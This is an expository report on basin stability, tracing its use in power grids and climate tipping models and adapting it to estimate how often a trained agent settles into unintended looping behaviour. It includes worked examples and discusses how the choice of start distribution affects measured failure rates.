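# Basin stability as a measure of how often a learned agent ends up in unintended behaviour

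## How a trained agent's behaviour divides its state space

Basin stability measures how likely a system is to settle into one lasting pattern of behaviour when it could also settle into another. Physicists developed it for power grids and climate models, whose long-run behaviour can depend on their starting condition. The same can be true of a trained agent. A warehouse robot might reach the loading bay from most places on the floor but, from a few others, circle one shelf until its battery runs out. The only difference between the two cases is where the robot started. An evaluator can calculate the share of starting conditions that lead to circling. This share is sometimes the probability that the robot will fail in this way, but determining when requires more exact definitions of "starting condition" and "settle" for a learned agent.

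### State, policy, environment and run

A *state* describes the whole situation at one moment, in enough detail to determine what can happen next. For the robot, it includes the robot's position, speed, battery charge and memory, and the positions of the shelves. The *state space*, S, is the set of all states. At each step the agent takes an *action*, such as a motor command. Its *policy*, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) represents it by a transition model p(x′ | x, u), the probability that state x′ comes next when the agent takes action u in state x. A *run* is the sequence of states that follows from one starting state.

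Engineers seldom write a policy for a complex task by hand. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the two usual substitutes: reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy by rewards for desirable behaviour, and imitation learning, which adjusts it by the gap between the agent's behaviour and an expert's demonstrations. Basin analysis in its simplest form begins after either process has finished. The policy no longer changes during a run. (If it did, the agent's adjustable weights would have to count as part of the state.)

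Suppose also that neither agent nor environment involves chance. The transition model then reduces to a function T(s, a), which gives the single state that follows action a in state s. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, put the policy inside this function and obtain the *closed-loop map*

f(s) = T(s, π(s)).

The right-hand side gives the state that follows when the agent takes the policy's action in s. f therefore maps states directly to states, with no separate action input. A run from s₀ is the sequence s₀, f(s₀), f(f(s₀)) and so on. If the policy is stochastic, each state has several possible successors, and the analysis requires absorption probabilities instead, which a later section covers.

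The map f exists only if the state determines its successor, and the agent's memory is the part of the state that is easiest to leave out. If a robot turns left at a junction on its first visit and right on its second, f would need two values at that junction if it were a function of position alone. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents built on recurrent networks, which carry an internal vector h from each step to the next. It therefore defines the state as the pair (s, h) of environment state and internal vector. It also treats the end of an episode as a transition in which the environment jumps back to a starting position while h carries over. With this definition, a memory of several hundred numbers adds several hundred dimensions to the state space, and a "start" has to specify a memory as well as a place.

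### Why every run ends in a cycle

Let S contain n states. After n steps, a run has n + 1 entries, so at least one state has appeared twice. Let j be the first step at which a state recurs, and let i be the step at which it appeared before, so that sᵢ = sⱼ. Because f gives each state exactly one successor, sᵢ₊₁ = sⱼ₊₁, sᵢ₊₂ = sⱼ₊₂, and so on. The run therefore repeats the states from sᵢ to sⱼ₋₁ forever. If j = i + 1, the cycle contains a single state with f(s) = s, called a *fixed point*.

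*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) applies this standard result to trained policies. Each cycle is an *attractor*. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of all states from which the run reaches it, including its own states. The *transient* is the part of a run before it reaches the attractor.

Every run enters some cycle and can never leave it for another, so each state lies in exactly one basin. The basins therefore partition the state space, with sizes that add up to n and shares that add up to 1. The proof does not assume that the agent is trained or competent, so a table of successors filled in at random would also have attractors and basins. We therefore learn about an agent from the sizes and locations of its attractors and basins, not from their existence.

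### Ten states by hand

Let the states be the numbers 0 to 9, with 0 as the goal.

| Start | Next state | Run | Ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, … | goal |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, … | goal |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 1, 0, … | goal |
| 3 | 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0, … | goal |
| 4 | 1 | 4, 1, 0, … | goal |
| 5 | 0 | 5, 0, … | goal |
| 6 | 5 | 6, 5, 0, … | goal |
| 7 | 8 | 7, 8, 7, … | loop |
| 8 | 7 | 8, 7, 8, … | loop |
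| 9 | 8 | 9, 8, 7, 8, … | loop |

The two attractors are the fixed point 0, which is the goal, and the loop between states 7 and 8. The goal's basin contains the seven states 0 to 6 and the loop's basin contains states 7, 8 and 9, so the basins make up 0.7 and 0.3 of the state space.

An ordinary policy can produce a loop of this kind. Suppose the agent always steps to the neighbouring cell with the highest estimated value, the rule Dash studied in small gridworlds. If the estimates have a false peak at cell 7, higher than anything within two steps of it, the agent moves onto cell 7, has to leave, steps to the best neighbour, and then returns to cell 7.

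Basin sizes can also change abruptly. If a little more training changes only the action in state 1, so that 1 now leads to 9, then states 2, 3 and 4 also end up in the loop because their paths pass through 1. The goal's basin shrinks to states 0, 5 and 6, and the loop's basin grows to the other seven, so the shares swap to 0.3 for the goal and 0.7 for the loop. The old and new policies still choose the same action in nine of the ten states. Basin size depends on how the steps connect, which a per-step error rate doesn't measure.

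The share of the goal's basin also differs from the success rate that most evaluations report. Dash separates the eventual basin, which allows a run unlimited time, from the set of starts that reach the goal within H steps, and counts only starts other than the goal itself. With unlimited time, six of the nine remaining starts succeed, or 0.67. With H = 2, a run from state 3 reaches the goal one step too late, and the rate falls to five in nine, or 0.56. The policy and the basin share of 0.7 are the same in both cases.

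### States that vary continuously

The counting argument fails for positions and speeds, which take a continuum of values, because a run can continue forever without returning to exactly the same state. A digital simulator has finitely many states, so a simulated run must repeat eventually, but the first repeat may come long after the simulation is stopped. In a continuous state space, an attractor is a bounded set that runs approach and stay near, and mathematicians differ on what else to require of it. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) discusses John Milnor's definition, which requires the basin to have positive measure, meaning that a random start has some chance of landing in it. This requirement suits an evaluator because behaviour that random starts never reach adds nothing to a failure rate.

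In practice, software detects attractors by looking for approximate repetition. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025) lays a grid over the state space and follows each run from cell to cell. The program records an attractor once the run has spent a preset number of consecutive steps in cells it had already visited. Some systems in the catalogue have no attractors because their runs escape to infinity, so the program has to sort their starting points by the exit each run takes. An evaluator of a continuous agent therefore needs a further category for runs that have left the region or have not settled by the time the simulation stops. Without it, the measured shares may not add up to 1.

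### Which attractors are unintended

An evaluator can compute the attractors from f alone, but must judge what the agent is for to decide which of them are unintended. If the robot's job is to patrol between 7 and 8, the loop is the intended behaviour and state 0 is a failure, because the patrol stops there permanently. The share of starting states that lead to unintended behaviour is then 0.7 instead of 0.3.

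Even the fixed point at the goal is partly a choice. Dash sets f(g) = g for every goal g by convention, which fits a task that ends on arrival. If the agent instead keeps running, and its policy in state 0 is to step to 9, then it only passes through the goal, and all ten states belong to the basin of the loop.

Nasir and Zenati look for "trap" states in a similar way. They simulate many runs, map where the runs end, and treat a concentration of endpoints as spurious if it lies outside a goal region, which the evaluator has to supply. Simply counting every loop as a failure would misclassify competent agents. Li and colleagues trained recurrent agents on mazes and on video games with randomly generated levels, and found that once the agents had adapted to a task, they settled into stable loops in which they reached the goal episode after episode. When the researchers disturbed either the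 environment or the agent's memory, the run soon returned to its loop.

The evaluator must also decide when two attractors count as the same behaviour. Datseris, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Global continuation as a complement to traditional continuation and bifurcation analysis*, leave this choice to the user of their software. In a model of neural activity, for example, they separated attractors by whether the oscillation was larger or smaller than a set threshold. A robot that can get stuck circling any of forty shelves has forty attractors, but for most purposes the evaluator can treat them as one behaviour. In this report, a *regime* is a lasting pattern of behaviour, made of one or more attractors, that an evaluator labels intended or unintended. Since basins do not overlap, the evaluator can add the shares of all those that lead to unintended regimes to get the *unintended basin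 share*.

### Two other uses of the word "basin"

Researchers also use "basin" for regions in the space of policies or network weights, where each point is a whole agent and each step is a training update. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proved for a small two-choice task that training takes initial policies below a threshold to the worse choice and those above it to the better one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses "basin" for the region of weights that flows towards low training error. These basins help determine which agent training produces, whereas the basins in the ten-state example describe where one finished agent goes.

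A third use of "basin" comes from forum debates about AI alignment. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argued that an AI whose preferences are close enough to acceptable would help its overseers correct the remaining flaws, so a neighbourhood of imperfect preferences would lead to good outcomes. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, replied that such correction removes the faults that tests can reveal but stalls before reaching those that appear only in new conditions. In this debate, a point is a set of preferences and a step is a round of redesign, so a measured basin of behaviour is not evidence for either side.

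### When size is probability

*Framework for global stability analysis of dynamical systems* (Datseris et al., 2023) treats the size of a basin as a fraction of the state space and defines it as the probability that a random initial condition converges to the attractor. In the ten-state example, the loop's basin is 0.3 of the state space, and the probability of ending in the loop is also 0.3 if the agent is equally likely to start in each state. That probability is 1 if operators always start the agent in state 9 and 0 if they always start it in state 3.

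Wagemakers's simplest example of a system with several outcomes is a tossed coin. If the toss is treated as deterministic, the initial impulse determines how the coin lands. Half of all possible impulses may well lead to heads, but a machine that flicks the coin in exactly the same way each time will always produce the same face. The even split between the basins is not enough to predict which face that will be. The prediction also requires a *start distribution*, written μ, which gives the probability of each start. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* therefore defines basin stability as the volume of a basin under μ, where weighting every state equally is only one possible choice.

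The probability that a run ends in an attractor exactly equals the probability under μ of starting in that attractor's basin, provided that starts are drawn from μ, f describes the deployed agent correctly, nothing disturbs the run, and the run lasts long enough to settle. Any of these conditions can fail for a deployed agent, so the question is when the size of a basin is still at least approximately the probability of ending there.

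## Basin stability and its use in power grids

Engineers usually use linear stability analysis, which calculates the response to a very small disturbance, to check that a system will hold its operating state. In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) argued that this check is too local for a system with several attractors, and proposed also estimating how much of the state space leads back to the desired attractor. Power grids have since become one of the main applications of this estimate.

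### What linear stability leaves out

Suppose a small disturbance moves a system by δ from a fixed point s* of its map f. Close to s*, f is almost linear, so the displacement is about Jδ after one step and Jᵏδ after k steps, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at s*. If every eigenvalue of J has an absolute value below 1, the displacement shrinks to zero, and the largest absolute value determines how fast. In continuous time, the displacement shrinks to zero if every eigenvalue of the linearised equations has a negative real part.

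This calculation uses f only in the neighbourhood of s*, so it doesn't show whether the system will return after a disturbance that carries it out of that neighbourhood. Menck and colleagues compare the system to a marble in a valley. The curvature at the bottom determines how the marble settles after a nudge, but whether a hard push sends it into the next valley depends on where the hilltop is. The recovery rate near s* and the size of the basin can change independently. In their simplified model of the Amazon rainforest, growing aridity shrinks the forest's basin while its linear recovery rate stays constant.

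### Definition and basic estimate

For an attractor A with basin B(A), the basin stability is

S(A) = μ(B(A)),

the probability under the start distribution μ that a start lies in the basin.

Earlier researchers had interpreted the volume of a basin as the likelihood that a system arrives at its attractor. Menck and colleagues also interpreted it as the likelihood that the system returns to the attractor after a random disturbance of any size. The formula is the same for both, but μ describes how the system starts for arrival and where disturbances push it for return.

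Calculating the volume of a basin exactly is rarely possible. Even for a bounded convex region in n dimensions, the best algorithm that Menck and colleagues knew of needed on the order of n⁴ steps, and the basins in their networks were not convex. They therefore estimated S by sampling:

1. Draw N starts independently from μ.
2. Simulate each one until it settles or a time limit expires.
3. Count the number M that end in A.
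4. Report M/N.

With 500 starting points, the standard error is below 0.023. The procedure needs only a simulator, a way to draw starting points, and a test for whether a run has reached A, so it works without derivatives or a formula for the basin's boundary.

### Regular and random networks

A power grid works only if all its generators keep to the same frequency, and some functions of the brain likewise depend on neurons firing in step. Linear theory predicts which networks should be best at this. It describes a network by its Laplacian matrix, which has each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair. Any small departure from synchrony is then a sum of patterns, one for each non-zero eigenvalue λ of the matrix. Menck and colleagues studied networks of Rössler oscillators, simple chaotic systems with three variables each. In these networks a pattern dies out if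 the coupling strength K, multiplied by λ, lies between 0.1232 and 4.663. One value of K has to satisfy this for all patterns at once, which is possible only if

λ_max / λ_min < 4.663 / 0.1232 ≈ 37.85.

A smaller ratio leaves a wider choice of K, so researchers use the ratio to measure how easily a network synchronises.

The networks had 100 oscillators with eight neighbours each on average. The researchers began with a ring in which every node was linked to its nearest neighbours, then moved one end of each link to a random node with probability p. At p = 0 the network is regular, and at p = 1 it is random. The eigenvalue ratio steadily improves as p rises. The ideal power grid would therefore be a random network by this linear measure, but real grids and neural networks are far more regular.

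Basin stability showed the opposite trend. When Menck and colleagues drew starting states from a box covering all 300 variables, the share that returned to synchrony fell roughly exponentially as p rose. They conjectured that real networks are a compromise between the two requirements. Their simulations show that the requirements conflict for these oscillators, but this is weak evidence about why real grids have the structure they do. The lower cost of short power lines would also make a grid regular, and a chaotic oscillator is a poor model of a generator.

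### The swing equation

The usual model of a grid's generators is the *swing equation*. For each node i, which may be a power station or a substation,

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ

dωᵢ/dt = Pᵢ − αωᵢ − Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ).

The phase θᵢ is how far the voltage cycle at node i runs ahead of a reference cycle at the rated frequency, 50 or 60 Hz. The rate at which this lead changes is ωᵢ, which is zero when the node is at the rated frequency.

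Pᵢ is the node's net power, positive for a producer and negative for a consumer. Surplus power that cannot leave the node speeds up its rotating machinery. The term −αωᵢ is damping. *Toward Dynamic Stability Assessment of Power Grid Topologies using Graph Neural Networks* (Nauck, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) derives it from droop control, in which a node feeds in less power when its frequency is too high and more when it is too low. The sum is the power that leaves over the lines. A line from i to j carries Kᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ), so the flow grows with the phase difference up to a quarter turn, where it reaches the line's capacity Kᵢⱼ, and then falls. All terms are per unit of inertia, so the same surplus changes the frequency of a heavy machine more slowly.

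The state of the grid consists of the phase and frequency of every node. Solving the equations forward by a fixed time step gives the map f. Operators want the grid to settle into the *synchronous state*, the attractor in which every ωᵢ is zero and the flows over the lines balance each Pᵢ.

The other attractors are easiest to see with one generator connected to a grid so large that its phase stays at zero. The second equation becomes

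dω/dt = P − αω − K sin θ.

*Synchronization of coupled wind turbines* (2026) applies a model of this form to a wind generator. It treats gusts and network faults as too large for linear analysis and samples the basin instead. The synchronous state is at sin θ = P/K and requires K to be at least P. But if a disturbance makes the generator turn fast enough, its phase keeps slipping past the quarter turn. The line then brakes it during half of each turn and accelerates it during the other half, and the two effects nearly cancel. Only damping is left to balance P, so the generator keeps rotating with ω near P/α. With P = 1 and α = 0.1, that is a permanent frequency deviation of about 10 in the model's units.

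The linear measure gives little information about this small model. Linearising the model at the synchronous state gives the eigenvalue equation λ² + αλ + K cos θ* = 0, where θ* is the phase in that state. Unless K is almost equal to P, both roots have real part −α/2, so small disturbances die out at the rate 0.05 whether the line is weak or strong.

The rotating state, by contrast, depends heavily on the line. In one full turn, P supplies the energy 2πP. With weak damping, even the slowest possible rotation loses about 8α√K per turn, so rotation can continue only if 2πP exceeds 8α√K, or

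K < (πP / 4α)².

For P = 1 and α = 0.1, the limit is about K = 62. Between K = 1 and K = 62, the generator can end up in either attractor, and above 62 it returns to synchrony from every starting state. In *Community consistency determines the stability transition window of power-grid nodes*, Kim, Lee and Holme (2015) describe how basin stability in the one-generator model rises gradually with K and then jumps to 1. The jump occurs because the rotating state disappears and its whole basin becomes part of the synchronous state's basin.

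### Disturbing one node at a time

A grid of 100 nodes has a 200-dimensional state space, but a fault usually begins in one place. Researchers therefore estimate *single-node basin stability*, Sᵢ. They draw a random phase and frequency for node i, leave all other nodes at their operating values, and count how often the grid recovers. This confines μ to a two-dimensional slice of the state space. Sᵢ still measures the whole grid's response, because a run counts as a recovery only if every node regains the rated frequency.

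Researchers let the phase take any value in a full turn but differ on the frequency range and the number of runs. The examples below include the Chilean grid that Kim, Lee and Holme simulated and two test grids. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019) used a 24-node test grid in *On structural and dynamical factors determining the integrated basin instability*, and Wolff, Lind and Maass (2018) used a 73-node one in *Power grid stability under perturbation of single nodes*. The last example is a set of artificial grids from Nauck, Lindner and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Basin Stability of Power Grids using Graph Neural Networks*.

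| Study | Grid | Range of ω | Runs per node | Every ω must end within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Chile, 420 nodes | −100 to 100 | 100 for each K | 0.05 of zero |
| Kim and colleagues | test grid, 24 nodes | −100 to 100 | 500 for each K | 0.05 of zero |
| Wolff and colleagues | test grid, 73 nodes | −2π to 2π (±1 Hz) | about 7,900, on a regular raster | 0.01 of zero |
| Nauck and colleagues | artificial, 20 or 100 nodes | −15 to 15 | 10,000 | 0.1 of zero |

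Basin stability depends on the range of disturbances considered, so values from different studies are not directly comparable. Wolff and colleagues chose a narrow range that still matches the largest deviations in the European blackout of 2006. Every node in their grid recovered from at least 70% of the disturbances, and most recovered from all of them.

### Dead ends

The cheapest way to connect a power station to a grid is by a single line, which makes the station a dead end. Kurths (2016), in *Quantifying Stability in Complex Networks*, reported that dead ends and the tree-like branches built from them greatly reduce basin stability. This result comes from simulations of 1,000 artificial grids, each with 135 lines and 100 nodes, half of them producers and half consumers, with 500 disturbances per node. The nodes next to a dead end were on average even less stable than the nodes at its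 tip.

The rotating states explain why. After a large disturbance to an ordinary node, the grid usually either recovers or ends up with that node rotating near Pᵢ/α while the rest stays almost synchronous. If the node is next to a dead end, the disturbance can also travel into the branch, so that the disturbed node recovers but the node at the tip keeps rotating. The grid can then reach one more attractor, and some of the starting states that lead to it would otherwise have led back to synchrony.

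The researchers then tried a repair on a model of the Northern European grid, which has 236 nodes and 320 lines. They joined each dead branch to the nearest suitable point elsewhere in the grid, which took 27 new lines. Basin stability rose substantially at 30 nodes, and no node remained below 0.3. Two nodes became less stable, and the researchers could not explain why.

Later work supports the finding only in part. In one version of their test grid, Wolff and colleagues also found the highest failure rates next to dead ends, but in a more detailed version the rates were highest at the nodes with the largest power input or output. In *Instability in Complex Oscillator Networks*, Nauck, Lindner and colleagues (2024) compared many measures of network layout and found that the measures' relation to stability often changed or even reversed between groups of networks. For example, the average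 number of lines at a node's neighbours correlated with basin stability at +0.45 in the Spanish grid and −0.52 in a synthetic Texan one. The researchers warn against treating such correlations, including the dead-end rule, as causal.

The Northern European repair is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the layout and measured again. However, 27 extra lines also strengthen the whole grid, so adding them elsewhere might have produced some of the same gain. It seems safest to treat dead ends as a common weakness whose importance has to be checked in each grid.

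### Stronger lines

Basin stability also depends on the transmission capacity K, and can change abruptly as K increases. Kim and colleagues raised K in their model of the Chilean grid, using the same capacity for every line. About 96% of the nodes went from never recovering to always recovering within an interval of K narrower than 0.1. The distribution of basin stability across the grid changed sharply between K = 1.2710 and K = 1.2725, an increase of about 0.1%. A few nodes changed much more gradually, and two of them reached a basin stability of 1 only at K = 13.1 and K = 14.7. These nodes tended to lie between tightly connected parts of the network, where a disturbance can arrive from several sides.

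Kim and colleagues compared nodes by adding up 1 − Sᵢ across all values of K, so a node scores high if it stays vulnerable even when the lines are strong. In the 24-node grid, this score had a correlation of 0.84 with the power a node produces or consumes, and almost none with its number of lines. A possible reason is that, in the one-generator model, the line capacity needed to rule out the rotating state grows with the square of P, so a station with twice the output needs lines about four times as strong. In five-node grids, Kim and colleagues also found low values at "gate-keeper" nodes, through which all the power from the only producer had to pass.

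Kim and co-workers had found in earlier simulations that basin stability can fall over part of the range as the capacity K rises. Basin stability measured at one value of K is therefore an unreliable guide to basin stability at nearby values, and even the ranking of two nodes can reverse.

### Predicting basin stability without simulating

Sampling takes a long time when every node needs thousands of runs. Nauck and colleagues needed about three hours on one processor for a grid of 20 nodes and 45 hours for a grid of 100. They therefore trained *graph neural networks* to estimate Sᵢ for every node from the layout of the grid and the power at each node. In such a network, each node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, so information spreads along the lines.

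Their first predictors, trained on 800 grids of each size, reached an R² of at most 0.45 on new 100-node grids. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that always gives the average.) For the 2022 follow-up, Nauck and colleagues generated ten times as many grids, which took about 700,000 processor hours in total. The larger predictors trained on these data gave results more than 1,000 times faster than simulation. By 2026, the best score on 100-node grids was 0.90 (Nauck, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Dynamic Stability Landscapes in Synchronization Networks*). The score fell to 0.74 when the same type of predictor was trained only on 20-node grids and tested on 100-node grids.

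Nauck and colleagues also trained predictors to produce a map for each node instead of a single number. They divided the range of disturbances into 20 × 20 cells and predicted the share of disturbances in each cell from which the grid recovers. The weighted average of the cells is the node's basin stability, so a user who wants a different μ can change the weights without new simulations. The maps also show which disturbances are dangerous. For a 20-node grid, the best predictor's list of the 20 smallest disturbances likely to destabilise it shared roughly 15 entries with the list from simulation. The overlap was about 14 for 100-node grids, and the exact weak points are evidently harder to predict than the average.

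These predictors are least reliable on unfamiliar networks. Nauck and colleagues tested two designs on the layouts of the German, French, British and Spanish grids, and scored the predicted maps by their similarity to the simulated ones. The design that had done slightly better on familiar, artificial 100-node grids reached 53–60%, while the other reached 79–85%. In their 2024 comparison of network measures, Nauck and colleagues found similar failures. For one type of oscillator, no predictor trained on networks with one average number of links worked on networks with a different average. A learned predictor can help operators decide which grids to simulate first, but new kinds of grid still need some simulation to check the predictions.

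### Why the grid is a favourable case

Basin stability suits power grids for three practical reasons:

- **Known equations.** The swing equation is a simplification, but it fits on one line and researchers can state which effects it omits. The policy of a trained agent is usually a neural network with no comparably short description.
- **A known desired state.** Operators want synchrony, and a program can recognise it by checking that every ωᵢ is close to zero. For many agents, an evaluator first has to find the lasting patterns of behaviour and then decide which are intended.
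- **Cheap simulation.** The 45 hours for a 100-node grid pay for a million runs, or about 0.16 seconds each. This advantage shrinks with size: for a synthetic Texan grid of 1,910 nodes, Nauck and colleagues used 127,000 processor hours for 1,000 runs per node, which is about four minutes per run.

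## Which starting states to count

An agent's unintended basin share, like the basin stability of a power grid, depends on the start distribution μ. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) describes μ as encoding what we know about how likely each disturbance is, so even a uniform μ is an assumption about those likelihoods.

A uniform μ assumes that the agent is equally likely to start in any state. In the ten-state example, where states 7, 8 and 9 lead to the loop, this gives an unintended basin share of 0.3. If operators instead start the agent in states 1 to 6 in 99% of runs and in states 7 to 9 in the other 1%, the share is 0.01, although the agent and its environment are the same.

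The choice of μ can also reverse a comparison between two agents. A second policy might alternate between states 5 and 6 forever if it starts in either, but reach the goal from every other state. Its unintended basin share is 0.2 under the uniform μ, which is better than the first policy's 0.3. Under the operators' μ, its share is 0.33, which is worse than the first policy's 0.01.

### What a uniform draw assumes

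A uniform distribution needs a region of finite size, and researchers often choose the region for reasons unrelated to real disturbances. Kim and colleagues kept the frequency range from their own earlier studies. For their oscillator networks, Menck and colleagues recommended a region in which the measured share usually exceeds 1/6, because 500 runs then give a standard error below a tenth of the share. They also tried a smaller region and found no qualitative difference, so their comparison of regular and random networks doesn't seem to depend on the exact choice of region.

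Uniform sampling also depends on the choice of variable. Sampling speed uniformly is no more neutral than sampling kinetic energy uniformly, but the two can give different failure rates. Suppose a robot gets stuck whenever it starts faster than 5 m/s, and its top speed is 10 m/s. Half of the starts fail if the evaluator draws speeds uniformly, but three quarters fail if the evaluator draws kinetic energies uniformly, because energy grows with the square of speed.

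### A forest with two stable states

Climate models are a good test of the uniform assumption because we know the climate's present state. Menck and colleagues used a model of the Amazon with one variable, the forest cover C, which runs from 0 to 1:

dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC  if C > C_crit

dC/dt = −xC  if C < C_crit.

Trees die at the rate x and regrow at a rate set by r, which is larger than x. They regrow only above the threshold C_crit, because the forest helps produce its own rain by taking up water from the soil through deep roots and releasing it into the air through leaves. The model has a forest state at C_F = 1 − x/r and a savanna state at C = 0. While C_crit lies between 0 and C_F, every start above C_crit leads to forest and every start below it leads to savanna. The forest's basin stability under a uniform μ is therefore 1 − C_crit. The threshold rises linearly as the region becomes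 drier, and the forest state disappears when C_crit reaches C_F.

For example, let r = 1 and x = 0.2, so that C_F = 0.8, and let C_crit = 0.5. The uniform μ gives the forest a basin stability of 0.5. But fires and logging only remove trees, so they can't raise the cover above 0.8. If the remaining cover is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.8, the forest recovers with probability 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. If fires and logging never remove more than a quarter of the forest, the cover never falls below 0.6 and the forest always recovers.

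The uniform figure can also be far too high. At C_crit = 0.79 the forest state is close to disappearing, yet the uniform μ still gives a basin stability of 0.21. Nearly all of this comes from starts with more trees than the forest state. If fires and logging can leave any cover between 0 and 0.8, the probability of recovery is only about 0.01.

Menck and colleagues acknowledged that the volume of a basin contains no information about the disturbances a system will undergo, and suggested combining it with a non-uniform distribution. Schultz and colleagues later included such a distribution, μ, in their definition.

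### Five tipping elements

Wunderling, Gelbrecht and colleagues (2020), in *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model*, applied basin stability to five parts of the climate system that may shift abruptly, known as *tipping elements*. These are the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic overturning circulation (which carries heat northwards), the El Niño–Southern Oscillation and the Amazon rainforest. Each element i has a state xᵢ, which is about −1 before it tips and about +1 afterwards:

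τᵢ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ³ + xᵢ + √(4/27) · ΔT/Tᵢ + (d/10) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ(xⱼ + 1).

With only the first two terms, an element that starts below 0 moves to −1 and one that starts above 0 moves to +1. The third term is the effect of global warming, ΔT. The factor √(4/27), about 0.385, is the push at which the untipped state disappears, so an isolated element tips once ΔT exceeds its critical value Tᵢ. The last term is the influence of the other elements, which is zero while they all stay at −1. The link strengths sᵢⱼ come from a 2009 survey of experts and can be negative. For example, meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, but a weaker circulation cools Greenland. The number d scales all the links together, and τᵢ sets how slowly each element changes.

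The critical temperatures and link strengths are uncertain, so the researchers drew 100 sets of values for each of 27 versions of the network, which differ in three disputed links. They ran each of these 2,700 sets from 320 starting states, ten for each of the 32 possible combinations of signs, with every xᵢ between −1 and +1. That required 864,000 runs for each pair of warming level and value of d. With 81 levels of warming, from 0 to 8 °C, and 51 values of d, the total was about 3.57 billion runs.

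Above 2 °C of warming, almost no starting states ended with no elements tipped. From about 4 °C, end states with four or five tipped elements dominated. Between 1 and 3 °C, the state with only the two ice sheets tipped also had a sizeable basin when the links between elements were weak.

If the warming and the links are both zero, each element stays on the side where it started, and each side is equally likely. The untipped state then gets (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 of the starts, or about 3%, and the other 97% end with at least one element tipped. That 3% would be the right probability for a planet whose ice sheets, ocean and forest began in random conditions, but Earth's pre-industrial climate corresponds to −1 for all five elements, and in the model it stays there forever.

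*Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming* (Wunderling, Donges and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same equations for four of the elements but starts every run untipped. Without warming, nothing tips. For warming up to 2 °C, at least one element tipped in 61% of runs. Because every run starts from the same state, all of this variation comes from the uncertain parameters. The researchers present the model as a source of hypotheses to test in more detailed models, and *Tipping points and cascading transitions* also treats such networks mainly as a tool for sensitivity analysis. The 61% is therefore not a forecast either, though the runs do start from a state that resembles the real one.

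The uniform draw is still useful for finding which combinations of tipped elements can persist and how their basins grow or shrink with warming. If a basin disappears, no choice of μ can make its state a likely outcome, but a small basin may still contain the Earth's current state.

### Impossible starting states

A uniform draw can also include states that could never occur. *Ambient Forcing* (Büttner, Kurths and Hellmann, 2022) dealt with this problem in power grids where some nodes always consume a fixed amount of power. At such a node, the voltage and current must match that power at every moment, and the currents must balance across the grid. If a program gives the node a random voltage and leaves everything else unchanged, these conditions no longer hold and the simulation can't start.

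The valid states form a surface inside the space of all variables, so a random point in that space has no chance of lying exactly on it. Standard methods can adjust a point until the equations hold, but they may change any variable, so the researcher can't confine the disturbance to one node. *Ambient forcing* instead moves along the surface:

1. Start from the grid's normal operating state.
2. Draw a random push F in the variables of one node.
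3. Remove the part of F that points off the surface, and move the state in the remaining direction. Repeat this continuously as the state moves.
4. Stop after a random time of up to one second and use the result as the starting state.

If the constraints are g(z) = 0, the state z follows dz/dt = P(z)F, where P(z) keeps only the directions in which g does not change.

For example, suppose the constraint is the circle x² + y² = 1, the state begins at (0, 1), and the push is one unit in the x direction. The projected motion is dx/dt = y² and dy/dt = −xy, which leads to about (0.76, 0.65) after one time unit. The push was only in x, but y had to change too, because changing x alone to 0.76 would have given (0.76, 1), which is not on the circle. Similarly, a disturbance at a constrained grid node spreads to its neighbours.

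An agent's possible states are also constrained. A uniform draw of positions would put some robots inside shelves, and a random memory vector may not match any history the agent could have had. An evaluator can adapt ambient forcing by starting from a valid state and briefly applying random shoves or motor commands in the simulator. The simulator keeps the robot out of the shelves, and the memory changes only through observations the agent could receive. This guarantees that the starting states are possible, but their probabilities still depend on how strong the shoves or commands are and how long they last.

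### Four start distributions for an agent

An evaluator of a trained agent can reasonably choose μ in at least four ways. For a language model, each choice would be a distribution over prompts. The table shows the result of each choice for the original policy in the ten-state example.

| Start distribution | Question | Example | Unintended basin share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training resets | Does the agent fail from the starts used in training? | states 3 to 6, equally likely | 0 |
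| Logged deployment states | How often does it fail in the use it has had so far? | 99% on states 1 to 6, 1% on states 7 to 9 | 0.01 |
| Deliberately disturbed states | How often does it fail after a disturbance of a given kind? | state 6 shifted by up to two places, so states 4 to 8 | 0.4 |
| All valid states | How much of the state space leads to failure? | all ten states, equally likely | 0.3 |

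*Training resets* are the states where the simulator places the agent at the start of each training episode. They are easy to sample, but training has optimised the agent for these states, so a low share of them leading to unintended behaviour is weak evidence about other starting states.

Deployment logs give the closest estimate of the probability an operator wants, provided the evaluator counts only starts, not every recorded state. A robot that circles a shelf for an hour may record thousands of states in the loop's basin, all from a single start. Van Kan, Jegminat and Donges (2021) avoided this problem in *Estimating nonlinear stability from time series data*, where they estimated basin stability from simulated climate records with occasional large shocks. Their program cuts the record at each jump, defined as a change at least ten times as large as those just before and after, and then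 counts where each segment settles.

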